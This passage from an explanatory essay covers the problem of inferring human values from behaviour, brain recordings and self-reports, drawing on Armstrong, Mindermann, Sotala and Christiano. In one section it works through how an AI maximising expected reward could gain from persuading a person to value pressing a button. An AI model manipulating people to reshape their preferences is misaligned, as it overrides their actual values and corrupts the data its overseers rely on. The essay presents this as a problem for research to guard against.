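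To find out whether Alice wants Bob or money, we would normally watch her in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her or when she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that this works, but thinks it does because we already assume a great deal about how people behave when they are in love or want money. Without those assumptions, there could be a strange Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money, so her behaviour would never reveal what she wants.

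Alice's algorithm might reveal her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her in a poker hand against Bob. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, but the first seems to belong to someone who wants money and the second to someone who wants to lose. Their theorem doesn't rule out inferring her reward from her algorithm, because it concerns policies, and different algorithms can produce the same policy.

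The inference relies on the names in the programs, which label one number as the chance of winning. Without the names, the first program contains a number that rises when Alice's cards are strong, and she calls when it is above a half. If the number is her chance of winning, she wants money. But she might have the rules backwards and think that weak hands win. The number would then be her chance of losing, and she would be calling because she wants Bob to have the pot.

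What makes a symbol inside a system stand for one thing in the world and not another? Philosophers call this the symbol-grounding problem. To learn what Alice's number stands for, we could check whether it drops when she sees two tens in Bob's hand, or whether it affects what she says about the rules. A brain's states have no names to show what they stand for, but in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong suggests that brain scans could provide part of the answer, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular ideas and images. Researchers who study artificial agents have also begun to combine evidence from behaviour with evidence from internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges whether an agent pursues its goal by what the agent believes about its surroundings as well as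 by their true state.

### What a record of three controllers would show

Suppose neuroscientists could record what each controller contributes to every choice. For the poisoned rat, they would find a planned value of −1, a cached value of +1 and no Pavlovian urge, and could measure how strongly each affects pressing. These measurements would single out the first row of the cheese table. The neuroscientists could also check whether the habit's signal responds to bad cheese or only to pressing, which would show whether the habit is a cached value or only a count of repetitions.

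Nobody can make such a record yet. The closest attempt in people may be the disputed work on prediction errors in the two-step task. The task is difficult partly because researchers usually label a signal by fitting a model to behaviour and looking for brain activity that follows one of the model's quantities. If the model is wrong, the label may be wrong too. In rats, experimenters can check a label more directly by switching off the brain region.

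A complete record would still not settle which signals count as the person's reward. Armstrong proposes an answer in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People build mental models of real or imagined situations and mark some outcomes in them as better than others. He calls a model with its marks a proto-preference, and assumes that a person's real preferences are made of these. Such marks exist in the brain, so neuroscientists could in principle find them.

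His critic in the discussion agreed that this was the most promising approach to learning values, but thought it still needed assumptions about which marks belong to the person. When you choose a birthday present for a friend, for example, you imagine how they would feel about it. Your brain then contains a model with your friend's marks on it, and a scanner that collected every mark would record your friend's wish for a book on sea fishing as yours. The critic also expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods were far from good enough and would not be ready in ten years. Armstrong conceded that, for now, the neuroscience was mostly at the science-fiction end of his proposal.

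The critic also asked how far reflexes express values. Armstrong answered that he didn't currently think they did, although a person's attitude to their own reflexes could count. Imagining situations and comparing outcomes is mostly goal-directed control, so the definition counts a person's plans but counts their urges only if they approve of them. Under this definition, the father who gets up for his crying baby because of an urge, and who has never thought about whether he approves of it, would have no preference for getting up. Yudkowsky's worry about love and friendship therefore applies to this proposal as well as to Muehlhauser's.

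Sotala instead suggests that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward and that now carry good or bad feelings of their own. When "wanting" and "liking" differ, he mainly chooses "liking", because "wanting" without "liking" seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Brain data could show that someone has high "wanting" and low "liking" for a drug, but Sotala based his choice of "liking" on his view of what matters to people.

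Looking inside might also reveal why people want things. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little they cared about, and people could now fly. A record of which rules people preferred before aeroplanes would not have shown this, because it would have left out their reasons.

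### Asking people about their mistakes

The person on the sofa can say "I've had enough" before reaching for the crisps and "I'm hopeless around these" afterwards. The theorem still applies to such statements on their own, but they may be easier to connect to reward than the act of reaching. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong lists several assumptions that could connect them. Besides the assumption about regret, we might assume that people describe their values truthfully in some circumstances, or that they are roughly right about their own emotions. He thinks all of these give access to the mental models people use to judge situations, which usually surface only in fragments such as "he's being silly".

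Someone still has to decide which statements to trust. Armstrong expects more truth from a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer than from someone in an insecure job speaking on stage in front of the whole office. This is sensible, but he notes that we probably use our own understanding of people to tell the two apart.

A correction may be better evidence than a complaint, because the person acts on it. An example in the discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* is an alien who sees people miss many chances to make money and concludes that they don't want to be rich. If the alien points out one of these chances and the person takes it, they probably hadn't noticed it before. But this is hard to tell, since they may have seen the chance long ago, taken a better one and forgotten about it. Asking the person on the sofa "do you want those?" has a similar weakness,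 because they may take the question as criticism and stop out of embarrassment.

People's judgements of mistakes vary with their culture, the order of questions and the arguments they have heard. Armstrong and Mindermann use this as part of their case that human values are complex, and add that people are partly blind to their own biases. They therefore reject the simple solution of letting each person decide which of their own actions were mistakes.

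Such variation weakens the evidence but does not necessarily make it useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who ate crisps out of habit say they wish they had stopped, and 20% of those who wanted the crisps say the same. The statement is then four times as likely from someone who ate out of habit. If we first ask about heart disease, the figures might rise to 90% and 60%, making the statement only 1.5 times as likely. An observer who knew all four percentages could allow for the order of the questions, but to measure them, the observer would need people whose eating they had already classified correctly. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) uses simulated agents to study how well actions reveal motives and beliefs, because nobody knows the true motives and beliefs of humans.

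Persuasion causes more trouble, because it may change what people want as well as what they say. If an advert manipulates people into buying something, a program that learns from purchases will conclude that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the purchases fit either a reward function that favours the product once the person has seen the advert, or an unchanged reward function that the advert has overridden. They propose a definition in which an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where they act badly by that function. We have to know the reward function to apply this definition, so we can't use it to find out what the function is.

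They also show that an AI can have a reason to manipulate. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a person's reward function is the ordinary one, by which the best life available is worth 10. It gives a 1% chance to the idea that, once persuaded, the person would truly value pressing a button all day, and a thousand presses would be worth 1,000. If the persuaded person's life is worth only 5 by the ordinary function, persuading them has an average value of

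$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 14.95$$

This is more than 10, so an AI that maximises the average would persuade them. So if we treat people's judgements as data, we also have to stop whoever collects the data from shaping it for their own convenience.

Designers sometimes influence people's answers deliberately and with good intentions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether designers can bring the preferences people express closer to the model that a learning algorithm assumes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour.) If they can, the algorithm is more likely to recover the reward function, provided that people have changed only how they express their preferences and not what they value. Their answers alone could not show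 which had changed.

### Armstrong's plan to build a reward function

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions people use to infer what others want, then applying them to anyone's behaviour. A critic objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves, because learning how a person makes such inferences requires knowing when they make them badly. Armstrong agreed that identifying the assumptions is no easier, but did not think either task was impossible.

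A person's partial preferences would then need to be combined into one utility function. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Armstrong's plan sorts them by level and combines them from the top down. For example, a wish to eat crisps is on a lower level than a wish not to be someone who always wants crisps, so the higher wish would influence how much the lower one counts. Armstrong is reluctant to discard any preference, even one the person would overrule, and would rather give it a very low weight.

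This procedure produces a single reward function because its designer made it do so. The result might be a good guide for someone who wants to help the person on the sofa, but it would not show that one reward function produced their behaviour. Armstrong seems to accept this, since he writes that people's models of each other's values exist in the world to be learned, but human values themselves don't.

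### Why better prediction is not enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a conclusion similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's, but without proving a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the *easy* goal inference problem, because real observers know much less, and he thinks it remains wide open.

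A perfect model of a beginner at chess would play like the beginner, mistakes included. Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but predicting someone's actions more accurately doesn't show which of them are mistakes. A strong chess player can identify the beginner's mistakes because the rules define winning. Nothing similar defines success for a whole life. Christiano therefore thinks that modelling a person's errors is the main part of the problem and is probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

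He accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. Most of the cheese calculations are reliable in the same way as the driving case, because nobody doubts that poison is bad for a rat.

Christiano's imagined table covers only behaviour, so brain data could in principle add something. He allows that progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but thinks it more likely to show that the question was not well defined. One reader of his post suggested a rule for that case, which is to keep people's options open whenever their preferences are unclear, even if they then get somewhat less of what they want. On the sofa, this would mean leaving the bowl within reach. But the rule itself makes a normative assumption,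 that people are better off with more options, and someone who avoids buying crisps because they can't resist them would disagree.
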